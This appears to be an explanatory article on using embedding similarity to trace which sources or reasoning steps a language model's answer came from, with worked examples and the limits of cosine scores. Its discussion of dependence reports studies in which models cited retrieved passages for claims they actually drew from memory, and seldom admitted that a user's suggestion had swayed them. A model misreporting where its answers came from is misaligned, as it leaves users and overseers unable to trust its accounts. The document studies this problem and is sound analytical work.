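# Embedding similarity as evidence of where a language model's output came from

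## What it means for an output to come from an earlier step

Output attribution means working out which earlier material a language model's answer came from, such as a document in the prompt, a search result, a remark the user made several turns ago, or a line of the model's own working. One common method is to convert the answer and each candidate source into lists of numbers called embeddings, then attribute the answer to the sources whose embeddings are closest to its own. This takes little compute and works on any text. It is harder to say how much it establishes, because "came from" has several meanings, and similarity in meaning is much stronger evidence for some of them than for others.

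### How a model writes its answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each point the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. If $C$ is the context (the instructions, documents and conversation that precede the response) and the response $R$ consists of tokens $r_1,\dots,r_n$, then the probability of the whole response is a product:

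$$p(R\mid C)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(r_i\mid C, r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})$$

Many models write a long reasoning trace before they answer, which includes any tool calls and their results. A step is one unit of the trace, usually a sentence. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied traces that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote for ten hard mathematics problems. The traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Since the model conditions each token on everything before it, every sentence in a trace is an input to the final answer in a trivial sense. Anyone who claims that the answer came from a particular sentence has to mean more than that the sentence came before it.

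One of their problems was how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. A much-shortened trace for it might run:

1. There are five base-16 digits and each takes four bits, so 20 bits.
2. But the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and a leading zero doesn't count.
3. So it has 19 bits.

The model then answers: "The number has 19 bits."

### Embeddings and the cosine

An encoder is a model, usually a different one from the model that wrote the answer, that reads a piece of text and returns a vector of fixed length. Its developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The vectors are long: all-MiniLM-L6-v2, one of six encoders compared in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026), returns 384 numbers per text. The similarity score of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors $u$ and $v$:

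$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For example, $u=(3,4)$ and $v=(4,3)$ each have length 5, and the sum of the products is $12+12=24$, so their cosine is $24/25=0.96$. The cosine of $u$ and $(-4,3)$ is 0 because they are at a right angle. The cosine of $u$ and $(6,8)$ is exactly 1 because doubling a vector changes its length but not its direction. Vectors that point in opposite directions have a cosine of −1.

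If an encoder spread its vectors evenly in all directions, two unrelated texts would score close to 0, give or take about 0.05 with 384 dimensions. Real encoders concentrate their vectors in a narrow cone, so unrelated texts can get a large positive score, and how large depends on the encoder.

The similarity formula is symmetric, so swapping the source and the output gives the same score, and the score doesn't show which text influenced the other. The formula also includes nothing about the model that wrote the output, so every score would be the same if a person had typed the same text without reading any of the sources.

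### Three questions in one

Asking where "19 bits" came from could mean asking which source has the same content. Step 3 matches it almost word for word. Step 1 is also close, since it gives a bit count for the same number, although the count is wrong.

The question could also be about support, meaning which source would, if true, make the answer true. Step 3 would, because it states the answer. Steps 1 and 2 would together, because 5 × 4 − 1 = 19, but neither is enough alone.

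The question could also be about dependence, meaning which source changed the model's answer. Presumably that is step 2, because before it the trace was heading toward an answer of 20. But the model might have noticed the leading zero a few sentences later anyway. Nobody can tell by reading the trace, because that depends on what the model would have written without step 2.

Researchers long used "attribution" for both the second and third questions. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) gave them separate names in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Corroborative attribution means identifying sources that support or imply a statement. They define it as a function that returns 1 if the source corroborates the statement and 0 otherwise, and they allow three readings of "corroborates": the source contains the same words, it contains a valid paraphrase,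 or it logically implies the statement. The first two cover much of the question about saying the same thing. Their survey of existing systems includes one that ranks web paragraphs by cosine similarity to the user's question, which they classify as corroborative. They also point out that the same sources would corroborate a sentence whichever model produced it, and the cosine score likewise doesn't depend on which model produced the text.

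Contributive attribution identifies sources that caused the model to make the statement. Worledge and colleagues first define it for training documents, by comparing the model with one trained without the document. Suppose a model gives the Moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. If a model trained without a particular document would answer "At least 3,000 kilometers", the document contributed, because the new answer no longer implies the old one. If the new model would answer "3,475,000 meters", the document did not contribute by this test, because only the wording changed. In an appendix, they extend the definition to sources in the prompt, by comparing the same model's output with and without the source. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adopts both terms and introduces a contributive method for prompts.

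Corroborative and contributive methods should give different results when a model misreads a fact, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out. Suppose a retrieved page reads "The museum opened in 1974 and added its east wing in 1998", and the model writes that the museum opened in 1998. Nothing on the page supports that, so a corroborative method should return nothing. A contributive method should return the sentence about the east wing, which somebody trying to fix the error needs to see. A similarity score would very likely pick out that sentence too, because it shares many words with the answer. The sentence would be the correct origin, but anyone who took the high score as a sign of support would believe a false date.

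A passage can also support an output without having contributed to it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested for this in *Cited but Unused*. They took questions that models had answered with citations to retrieved passages, replaced a value in those passages with a false one, and asked again. If a model reported the false value, it was relying on the passages, and if it repeated the original value, it was answering from memory, meaning what training had stored in its weights. Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that the test could classify came from memory. In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, claims from memory carried citations about as often as claims from the passages did. Automatic checks of whether a passage supported the claim did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of claim apart.

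*From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey of evidence tracing in AI agents, notes that the same retrieved passage is "evidence" to attribution researchers, "context" to people who build retrieval systems and a "taint source" to security researchers. The survey also treats support for claims as only part of provenance, because an agent may have produced the source itself, through a tool call or by writing to its memory, in which case the source has its own history.

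### Dependence

An output depends on a source if the output would have been different, or less probable, had the source been absent or different. The idea is David Lewis's. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets it out, Lewis first said that one event depends causally on another if it would not have happened without it, and later loosened this for a world with chance in it: without the first event, the chance of the second would have been much lower. The looser version suits language models, which usually draw their tokens at random from a distribution. As a formula, with $C\setminus s$ for the context without source $s$:

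$$\Delta(s)=\log p(R\mid C)-\log p(R\mid C\setminus s)$$

If removing a passage lowers the probability of the answer from 0.60 to 0.06, $\Delta$ is 2.3 in natural logarithms. If the probability falls only to 0.55, $\Delta$ is 0.09. A negative value means that the source made the answer less likely. $\Delta$ uses logarithms because the probability of a long response is a product of many numbers below 1, and logarithms turn that product into a sum over tokens.

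The definition doesn't specify what to put in the source's place. Deleting a passage and altering it are different experiments, and the size of the alteration also matters. When Abbas and colleagues moved a date by two to five years, one 7-billion-parameter model kept its original answer in 4.6% of the decided cases. When they moved it by 120 to 200 years, the model did so in 16.3%. So a claim that an answer depended on a passage is incomplete without a description of the deletion or alteration used to test it.

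When an output resembles an earlier step without depending on it, the two often have a common cause. Suppose the prompt contains a sales figure, and both step 5 and the answer repeat it. The model may have copied the figure from the prompt both times. Lewis's rule for such cases is to hold the past fixed, which here means imagining step 5 removed and the prompt unchanged. If the figure would still appear in the answer, the answer did not depend on step 5.

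Dependence is also narrower than causation. In a standard example, two assassins aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second, who would otherwise have shot him, sees this and holds fire. The first assassin caused the death, but the death did not depend on that shot. Language models often have similar backups, because a second passage may contain the same fact or the model may already know it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) describes how a passage that supports the answer can score near zero on removal tests because the weights hold the same information. A low $\Delta$ therefore shows that the source was dispensable, but not that the model ignored it.

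Asking a model whether its output came from an earlier step is not a reliable way to find out. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested eleven frontier models on questions where the user had suggested an answer. Any user can see whether the reply agrees with the suggestion, so the useful thing to know is whether the reply depended on it. When a suggestion had influenced the reply, nine of the eleven models credited it in only 1% to 31% of cases.

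### Direct and total effect

A source can affect an answer by more than one route. A hint in the prompt, for example, can affect the answer directly and also by changing the reasoning trace, which in turn affects the answer. In the second route, the trace is a mediator, a later step through which an earlier one has its effect. The total effect of the hint is the change in the answer when the hint is added or removed and everything after it is allowed to change too. The direct effect is the change in the answer when the hint is added or removed but the trace is held fixed.

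The distinction between total and direct effects is older than language models. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) illustrates it with a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. A doctor needs the total effect to decide whether the drug helps patients who keep taking aspirin as they choose, while a manufacturer needs the direct effect to judge whether a headache-free version would still work.

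Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, applied Pearl's definitions to hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". Write $x$ for the plain question and $x_h$ for the question with the hint, $c$ and $c_h$ for the traces the model writes in each case, and $p$ for the probability of the hinted answer. Averaged over questions, the effects are:

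$$\text{direct}=p(x_h,c)-p(x,c)\qquad \text{indirect}=p(x,c_h)-p(x,c)$$

The indirect effect is the change in $p$ when the model reads the plain question with the trace it wrote after seeing the hint. The total effect is $p(x_h,c_h)-p(x,c)$. As an invented example, let $p(x,c)=0.10$, $p(x_h,c)=0.30$, $p(x,c_h)=0.40$ and $p(x_h,c_h)=0.75$. The direct effect is then 0.20, the indirect effect 0.30 and the total effect 0.65. The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total, because the hint and the altered trace can reinforce each other.

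In three small models, Zaman and Srivastava found that the professor's hint had an indirect effect even in traces that did not mention it. The hint changed what the model wrote, and the changed text affected the answer. The automatic judge used to detect mentions caught only 31% of those that people found, so some of the traces classed as not mentioning the hint probably did name the professor. Still, the result is a problem for tracing influence by resemblance, because a source can affect an answer through steps that do not resemble it.

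The bits example has the same structure. If we delete step 2 but keep step 3, the model will almost certainly still answer 19, because that answer is in step 3, so the direct effect of step 2 is close to zero. If we delete step 2 and have the model rewrite the rest of the trace, it may well answer 20. Both results are correct, but reporting one without specifying which will mislead readers. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) uses the second approach to define a necessary step, replacing the step, regenerating what follows, and comparing answers. Bogdan and colleagues measured influence between sentences both ways, by rewriting the trace from a given sentence onward (total effect) and by blocking the model's access to that sentence while keeping the later text (direct effect). The two sets of scores agreed only loosely, with an average rank correlation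 of 0.20.

### What each kind of method measures

A similarity score measures how close a source and an output are in one encoder's vector space. An ablation removes a source, runs the model again, and measures how much the output or its probability changes. Gradient methods measure how sharply the output's probability would respond to a very small change in the source's internal representation. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that such local sensitivity is not necessarily the effect of an intervention anyone cares about. Attention methods measure how much weight the model's layers placed on the source's tokens while computing the output. Bogdan and colleagues note that this weight is not in itself a measure of cause.

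Ablation requires running the model again, and gradients and attention require access to its internals. A similarity score requires only the two texts and an encoder, so it is often the only one of these four methods that someone with only a transcript can use.

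## How to score earlier steps by embedding similarity

Scoring by similarity takes seven operations: split the trace and the output into units, choose an encoder, embed every unit, compute the similarity scores, aggregate them, apply a threshold and report the links that are left. A short program can do all of it. Most of the operations involve a choice, though, and different choices can credit different steps. A small trace makes this easier to follow. Pens cost 3 dollars each, and Dana buys 4 and pays with 20 dollars. How much change does she get? Suppose a model writes:

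1. Each pen costs 3 dollars, and Dana buys 4 pens and pays with 20 dollars.
2. I need to find the total cost and then subtract it.
3. 4 × 3 = 12.
4. Dana's change is what is left of her 20 dollars after paying for the pens.
5. 20 − 12 = 8.

It then answers: "Dana gets 8 dollars in change."

### Splitting the text

Researchers have no agreed definition of a step. The definition varies with the model, the problem and the purpose of the research, as Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) note in *TRACES*, a method for stopping a model once it has reached its answer. Most researchers cut the trace at every blank line, according to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), which uses several models to look for defects in a trace. This works when a model leaves a blank line between thoughts, but less well when it uses single line breaks, and it can chop code or a long derivation into fragments. *Reasoning Jury*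 therefore cuts only where the text before the blank line ends in a period, question mark or exclamation point. A strong language model can also insert the boundaries, but this costs more.

Traces can also be split into sentences instead of paragraphs. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, sorted the paragraphs of many traces into seventeen types of reasoning, such as planning, deduction and checking. They found that 82.2% of paragraphs contained exactly one type, so a paragraph is usually a coherent unit. Splitting 100 traces by sentence gave them about 1.63 times as many units, which meant more labeling. In similarity scoring, an extra unit takes almost no extra computation, and a link to a sentence is more precise than a link to a paragraph.

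But a sentence can lose its meaning when it stands alone. "20 − 12 = 8" doesn't mention Dana or change, so an encoder given only that text has little to connect it with the answer. If steps 4 and 5 were combined into one unit, a link to that unit would at least include the subtraction, although the score would not show which step produced the match.

Very long units have a different problem, because text beyond the encoder's token limit has no effect on the unit's vector. Bogdan and colleagues ran all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the small encoder that many of these studies use, with a limit of 256 tokens.

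### Choosing an encoder and a pooling rule

The encoder can be a separate model or the model that wrote the output. If it is the model that wrote the output, the vectors are its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) argues for using hidden states because the model already computes them as it writes, whereas a separate encoder needs extra runs and splits the text into different tokens. The same word also gets a different hidden state at each position, so two occurrences of "yes" do not automatically match.

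Hidden states can work well for tracing copied text to its source. When models answer questions about a document, they often copy phrases word for word and join them with their own text. *Peering into the Mind of Language Models* (Phukan, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2024) used hidden states to find the copied phrases and where they came from, and did as well as GPT-4 or better.

Someone with only a transcript has no access to the model's hidden states. Hidden states also carry information from everything earlier in the context. Those for step 5 partly reflect steps 1 to 4, so two steps may score high because they share a context. Running each step through the model separately can avoid this, as *CoRE* (2025) does in a method for judging a model's reasoning, but getting the vectors then takes extra computation. For most tracing, a separate encoder is the practical choice, although it has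 weaknesses too, including with numbers and negation.

Either kind of model computes one vector per token, and pooling turns these into one vector per unit. Mean pooling averages them. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) points out that averaging dilutes a signal present in only a few tokens, such as the "8" in Dana's answer, which is one token among half a dozen or so. Last-token pooling keeps only the final vector, which suits models that process text from left to right, because only the final token's vector can reflect all the other tokens. Max pooling takes the largest value in each dimension, which preserves rare signals but makes the result more sensitive to outliers.

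No pooling rule is best in every setting. In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025), last-token and mean pooling differed by only about 0.01 on a 0-to-1 accuracy measure, and each scored higher on one of two datasets. *ReverseEOL* (2026) found last-token pooling best when the model is prompted to sum up a text in one word, presumably because the prompt concentrates the text's meaning at the last position.

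For text that a model is generating, the result was the opposite. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) had a model describe the scenes in 1,024 image captions, then measured the extent to which captions of similar images got similar vectors. Averaging the vectors of the generated tokens worked better than using any single token, including the last. Averaging over the prompt's tokens didn't help, and the prompt's vectors matched the images much less well than those of the generated text (0.184 against 0.410). This matters for tracing because many sources are in the prompt, while the output is always generated, so comparing their hidden states may mean comparing a poor vector with a good one. A ready-made sentence encoder treats both texts alike and has a preset pooling rule.

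### Computing the scores

Scale every vector to length 1, so that a cosine is just a sum of products. With $m$ sources $s_1,\dots,s_m$ and $n$ output units $o_1,\dots,o_n$, put the source vectors in the rows of a matrix $S$ and the output vectors in the rows of a matrix $O$. One multiplication then gives every score:

$$M=SO^{\top},\qquad M_{ij}=\cos(s_i,o_j)$$

A trace of 144 sentences and an answer of ten would take 154 runs of the encoder and yield 1,440 scores. Dana's answer is one sentence, so its matrix has a single column. The scores in this table are invented:

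| Step | Text | Score (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Dana's change is what is left of her 20 dollars after paying for the pens. | 0.79 |
| 1 | Each pen costs 3 dollars, and Dana buys 4 pens and pays with 20 dollars. | 0.58 |
| 2 | I need to find the total cost and then subtract it. | 0.41 |
| 5 | 20 − 12 = 8. | 0.36 |
| 3 | 4 × 3 = 12. | 0.18 |

Step 4 ranks first, although it computes nothing. It shares "Dana", "dollars" and "change" with the answer, and both sentences are about the money she gets back. The model could have written the same step 4 and then gotten the subtraction wrong. Step 5, the only step that contains the result, ranks fourth. Step 3 ranks last, although step 5 uses its 12. The ranking is reasonable as a list of which steps resemble the answer, but its top step doesn't show where the 8 came from.

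### Turning scores into links

The highest score in an output sentence's column identifies the best match for that sentence. To score a whole document or trace against the sentence, one can use the maximum of its units' scores, their mean, or the mean of the $k$ highest. For Dana's trace, the maximum is 0.79, the mean is 0.46 and the mean of the top two is 0.69. A single close match is enough to make the maximum high, and the maximum tends to rise with the number of candidates because each one is another chance of a high score. The mean can be low for a long document that contains only one relevant sentence. Averaging the top $k$ is a compromise, but it requires choosing $k$.

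An early use of the maximum on reasoning steps is *ROSCOE*, a set of automatic scores for step-by-step reasoning by Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022). For each step $h_i$ they find the most similar sentence $s_j$ in the problem statement and rescale the cosine to run from 0 to 1:

$$a_i=\frac{1+\max_j\cos(h_i,s_j)}{2}$$

Then they average $a_i$ over the steps. Suppose a trace has three steps whose best cosines are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Their rescaled scores are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.55, which average 0.80. The average is high even though one step resembles nothing in the problem, and the rescaling gives that step more than half the maximum score. The average measures only how closely the trace follows the problem statement. They call it "faithfulness", which could mislead anyone who takes the word to mean that the trace reflects how the model reached its answer.

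*ROSCOE* also compares in the other direction, finding the step most similar to each sentence of the problem. This reverse comparison shows which sources have no counterpart in the output, while the original one shows where each output sentence might have come from.

Taking a maximum can also hide near-ties. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) compared each sentence of a trace with all earlier ones and counted it as redundant if its highest similarity score was above 0.85. In the traces of three wordy models, 16% to 31% of sentences were redundant. An answer that resembles one of those sentences will usually resemble its near-copies too, so the top score may be only slightly higher than the next.

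Scoring also requires deciding how many links to allow. A one-to-one rule gives each output unit at most one source and each source at most one output unit. That suits a translation, where most sentences have a counterpart, but an answer usually draws on several steps, so a trace needs at least many-to-one links. Vecalign, a program for aligning translated texts, allows many-to-many links by embedding overlapping blocks of neighboring sentences. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) describes using it to match plain-language versions of medical abstracts to the originals. The task required a source for every output sentence, so the organizers usually joined an unmatched passage to the next one, a choice they call arbitrary. This was sensible for grading, but a record of origins made this way would contain links with no evidence behind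 them.

A threshold lets the procedure return no source. In the pen example, a threshold of 0.5 links the answer to steps 4 and 1, and a threshold of 0.8 leaves it with no source. The threshold has to drop to 0.36 to include step 5, and that also includes step 2.

Thresholds do not transfer well from one study to another, because researchers set them for different purposes. Roytburg and colleagues checked their 0.85 by hand. Bogdan and colleagues used the same encoder to judge whether a rewritten sentence kept the original's meaning, and set the threshold at 0.8 because that was the median similarity in their data. Half the pairs in any dataset score above the median, whatever the pairs mean, so their choice is no reason to use 0.8 elsewhere. It is safer to label a sample of pairs from the same kind of text and find the similarity below which people stop accepting the match.

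The report should then state the splitting rule, the encoder, the aggregation and the threshold, since changing any of them can change the links. It should also list the next-highest-scoring steps, because reporting only that "the answer came from step 4" leaves out the rest of the table, including the line with the 8 in it.

### Why people use it

Similarity scoring takes little compute because the encoder is far smaller than the model under study and reads each text only once. The method needs only a transcript, so it also works on commercial systems and on old conversations with models that are no longer available.

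However, the transcript has to contain the actual reasoning trace. Roytburg and colleagues left models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet out of their study because the companies' interfaces return only summaries of the reasoning. A sentence in a summary may closely resemble the answer, but it was not in the model's context when the model wrote the answer.

The results are also easy to read. Each link is a pair of passages, which a person can compare in seconds without knowing anything about the model's internals. For example, anyone can see that step 4 contains no subtraction. But automatic systems often act on the score alone, without anyone comparing the passages.

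### A filter for unsupported sentences

Guardrails AI's *Provenance Embeddings* (2024) is a filter that developers place between a language model and the user to catch statements that the source documents do not support. It splits the sources and the output into chunks, embeds them all with the same encoder and compares each output chunk with the $k$ nearest source chunks. By default it checks each sentence separately, but it can also check the text as a whole. Developers can set it to raise an error, delete a failing sentence or prompt the model again.

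The filter's threshold is a cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, so a lower threshold is stricter. The default of 0.8 accepts any sentence with a similarity above 0.2, which is very lenient. The documentation describes the setting as the minimum distance, but it is the maximum that the filter accepts. Anyone who reads "threshold 0.8" in a configuration file as a similarity of 0.8 will believe the check is far stricter than it is.

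The company's example uses a distance threshold of 0.2. The sources include "The sun is a star" and a sentence about the sun rising in the east and setting in the west. An output that combines these two sentences passes, but "Pluto is the farthest planet from the sun" fails because no source supports it.

A longer demonstration, Guardrails AI's *Adding Provenance guardrails to the workflow*, uses a distance of 0.3 and a long article on cats that avoid the litter box. The filter correctly deletes a made-up claim that cats love lollipops. It also deletes the advice to put the box "away from heavily trafficked and noisy areas", although the article tells owners to keep it in "a quiet, low-traffic spot". The filter may have missed this match because the chunk containing the article's advice was mostly about other things. It keeps a sentence telling owners not to punish the cat, which the article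 never mentions. That sentence begins with advice to keep the litter box clean, which the article does give, and the two pieces of advice share one vector.

### Matching extracted symptoms to a clinical note

*A Large Language Model Based Pipeline for Review of Systems Entity Recognition* (Nghiem, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that extracts symptoms from doctors' notes and finds where each one appears in the text. It works on the section that lists which symptoms a patient has or denies. The language models often rephrase what they extract, and a plain text search then fails. The system instead embeds every run of consecutive words in the section and picks the run most similar to the model's phrase. For example, it correctly traces "skin concern" to "concern about her skin".

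A section of $m$ words has $m(m+1)/2$ runs of consecutive words. The sections in the study averaged 65 words, which gives 2,145 candidate runs, and the matching took about two seconds per note on one consumer graphics card. Searching runs of every length avoids having to choose a unit, but this is practical only because the texts are so short. A trace of 4,000 words would have about eight million runs.

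Nghiem and colleagues tested four models on 24 notes in which people had marked 340 symptoms and diseases. Without the matching step, the models' output overlapped with 77.4% to 93.2% of the marked items, depending on the model. With it, the range was 88.8% to 97.6%.

The system has no threshold, however, so every phrase gets a source. One note reads "No nausea, vomiting, or diarrhea", and from it the models extracted "fever", "headache" and "back pain", none of which it mentions. The system matched these to "nausea" and "vomiting", so a doctor checking the record would find a source for an invented fever. Replacing extracted phrases with their matches may also inflate the accuracy figures. For the smallest model, the number of extracted items that matched nothing the annotators had marked fell from 35 to 4, and some of that drop could come from invented items that the system replaced with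 real entries. A threshold would let the system return no match, but a lenient one might still accept "nausea" for "fever", since both are common symptoms.

### Comparing a trace with its answer

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) also used these scores in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* to study how a trace approaches its answer. They took 60 competition mathematics problems and had two models write 64 traces for each. They started a new step at each "Alternatively", a word that often marks a change of approach, and compared every step with the model's conclusion. The first step was the most similar to the conclusion, and the scores declined from there.

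They suspected that the first step also had the most influence and tested this separately. They took a correct conclusion, removed the sentences that gave the answer away, changed the answer wherever it still appeared, and put the text at the start of a new trace. Accuracy fell from 94.8% with the correct version of this text to 28.5% with the altered version in one model, and from 71.4% to 37.0% in the other. So an early error can lower accuracy a lot. But they put the error in an edited conclusion rather than in the first steps that had scored highest, and they did not test the same error later in a trace. The experiment therefore does not show that the similarity ranking had found the most influential step.

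The ranking could have more mundane explanations. The first step, which is everything before the first "Alternatively", is often a complete attempt at the problem, so it may resemble the conclusion, which is also a complete solution. Steps can also be long, and if the encoder had its usual limit of 256 tokens, it embedded only the start of each long step. A model tends to restate the problem at the start of the first step.

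Guo (2025), in *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction*, tested whether similarity can tell good reasoning from bad. The material was a set of solutions by the model Qwen2.5-32B to problems from MATH, a standard collection. After each step $k$, Guo took the question and all the steps so far, $C_k$, and compared their mean-pooled vector $\bar{e}(C_k)$ with that of the correct answer $Y$:

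$$\cos\big(\bar{e}(C_k),\,\bar{e}(Y)\big)$$

The score generally rose as a solution went on, but the curves for correct and incorrect solutions barely separated. The pen example suggests why. If step 5 read "20 − 12 = 9", the text would still be about pens, dollars and change, so an average over all its tokens would hardly move. Guo compared the text with the correct answer, which is not always the one the model gave, so the result is about correctness and doesn't settle where the model's answer came from. Still, a rising score is not evidence that the reasoning is making progress.

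A different measure did separate correct solutions from wrong ones. Guo had a second model read each solution step by step and measured that model's uncertainty about the tokens of the correct answer. The uncertainty fell steadily in correct solutions. In wrong ones it fell less, and on the harder types of problem it often stayed flat or rose. Computing this measure requires access to a model's token probabilities and, in Guo's version, the correct answer.

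## How much a high similarity score should count

A similarity score, such as the top score of 0.79 in the pen example, is evidence only when compared with the scores the same encoder gives to pairs of texts where neither influenced the other. Even a score higher than all of those may prove little if what the two texts share would appear in any competent answer.

### Why a raw score has no fixed meaning

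Researchers call the crowding of vectors into a narrow cone anisotropy, and a small calculation shows how much it can raise a score. Suppose each text's vector has length 1 and consists of a part common to all texts, in the direction $m$, and a part specific to that text, in the direction $a$ or $b$. All three directions have length 1, and $a$ and $b$ are at right angles to $m$:

$$u=0.8m+0.6a,\qquad v=0.8m+0.6b,\qquad \cos(u,v)=0.64+0.36\,(a\cdot b)$$

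If the specific parts have nothing in common, $a\cdot b$ is 0 and the score is still 0.64. If they are moderately close, with $a\cdot b=0.5$, the score is 0.82. With an encoder whose common part had a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.8, the scores would be 0.09 and about 0.55. So a pair can score 0.82 with one encoder and about 0.55 with another, even when $a\cdot b$ is the same for both.

One partial fix is to average the vectors of a few hundred texts of the same kind, subtract that average from every vector, and compute the cosines again. This would recover the 0 and the 0.5 in the toy example, but real encoders have more complicated geometry. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) gives a simple check of whether the cosine is reliable for a given encoder, meant to catch systems whose failures would otherwise go unnoticed.

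Length can matter too, at least for encoders that average their token vectors. Suppose each token's vector has a common part with a squared length of 0.2 and a random part with a squared length of 0.8. Averaging $n$ tokens leaves the common part intact, while the random parts mostly cancel and shrink to a squared length of about $0.8/n$. Two unrelated texts of $n$ tokens each then have a cosine of roughly

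$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.8/n}$$

which is 0.20 for one token, 0.71 for ten and 0.96 for a hundred. Real tokens in a sentence are not independent of each other, and training pushes unrelated texts apart, so the effect in a good encoder should be much smaller than this. But it is a reason not to judge a score between two paragraphs by the scores of short sentences.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, had already described a more basic problem, which is that the cosine between two items can change while a model's predictions stay the same. They studied simple models, like those that recommend films, that give every user and item a vector and use the dot product of the two to predict whether the user will choose the item. If two items have vectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ and a user has the vector $(6,1)$, the predictions are 7 and 5, and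 the cosine between the items is 0. Multiplying the first entry of each item's vector by 3 and dividing the first entry of the user's vector by 3 changes the items to $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$ and the user to $(2,1)$. The predictions are still 7 and 5, but the cosine is now 0.8.

For one standard way of training linear embedding models, Steck and colleagues proved that differently scaled versions of the embeddings satisfy the training objective equally well, so their cosine similarities are arbitrary. One extreme scaling makes every item completely dissimilar to every other. A second training method fixes the scaling, but they left open whether the resulting cosines measure meaning well. Their proofs cover only linear models and their experiments used simulated data, but they expected deep networks to have the same problem or a worse one.

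How far this warning applies to sentence encoders depends on how developers trained them. Steck and colleagues suggest training on the cosine itself as one remedy, and many sentence encoders are trained this way. According to *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026), Huber and Opitz found in the same year that for encoders trained to pull matching texts together and push others apart, the similarity function used in training is already close to the best choice. The warning is therefore more serious when a language model's hidden states are used as embeddings, because learning to predict the next token does not directly train the cosines between them to be meaningful.

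Scores can also be too low. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found that cosines from BERT, an older encoder, understate how similar people judge common words to be. The effect remained after they controlled for words with several meanings, and they traced it to how often a word occurs in the training data. They tested words in context, not whole sentences, so it is unclear how much of the effect remains when word vectors are pooled into a single embedding.

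### Changes that a score barely registers

Some small edits reverse a sentence's meaning but change its embedding only slightly. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have a high cosine similarity. Most of the general-purpose encoders failed a simple test in *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), which required them to place the first of three sentences much closer to the second than to the third.

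*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) reports a similar result for scientific text. It used the encoder GTE-large-en-v1.5 to compare a model's conclusion, the reference answer and a negated version of the reference answer, among other sentences. The reference answer was closest to the model's conclusion, and its own negation came second.

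*The Sound of Absence* (2026) helps explain what goes wrong, although it concerns encoders for searching audio with text. Moving the negation in a query changes "rain without thunder" to "thunder without rain". In an encoder called CLAP, queries changed this way had a similarity of 0.70 with the originals, compared with 0.58 when the sounds were changed instead. In a second encoder, WAVE-7B, the similarity after moving the negation was 0.90. The vectors mostly reflected which sounds the query mentioned, and much less which one it excluded. If text encoders have the same weakness, a high score between a step and an answer mainly means that they mention the same things.

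Numbers are a bigger problem for tracing, because a copied figure is often the best clue to where an answer came from. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 encoders on a retrieval task that depended on numerical details. Their average accuracy was 0.54, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Accuracy was highest, at 0.62, on decimals such as 0.5 and 0.8, and no better than guessing on four-digit whole numbers. Encoders built from large language models averaged 0.56, about five percentage points above the older type, so a larger encoder helps only slightly.

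A year later, *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* compared embedding similarity with how alike two numbers look as text and how close they are in value. In 19 of 24 encoders, similarity followed the numbers' appearance more than their value. Such an encoder would tend to place 1,999 nearer to 1,199 than to 2,000. This is partly useful for tracing, since a copied number keeps its digits. But if an encoder puts 1,347 and 1,374 in almost the same place, its similarity scores can't distinguish a copied figure from a different one.

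A practical approach is to search for numbers, names and unusual phrases as plain text and keep the result separate from the similarity score. Fine-tuning the encoder can also help. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* describes fine-tuning an encoder on generated examples of negated and hedged sentences to make it more sensitive to both. Readers of someone else's analysis usually can't assume the encoder was trained this way.

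### Building comparison scores

A raw similarity score has no fixed meaning, so it should be compared with the scores of texts that could not have influenced the output, to see how often they score as high. The difficulty of this test depends on the comparison texts. Sentences from random web pages make it very easy to pass, because almost any step in a trace about pens will score higher than they do just by mentioning pens.

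Steps from a different question on the same topic make a stricter comparison, because they use much the same vocabulary and style of working. For the pen example, these could come from the model's traces on other shopping problems. A step that scores well above them shares something with the answer besides the subject.

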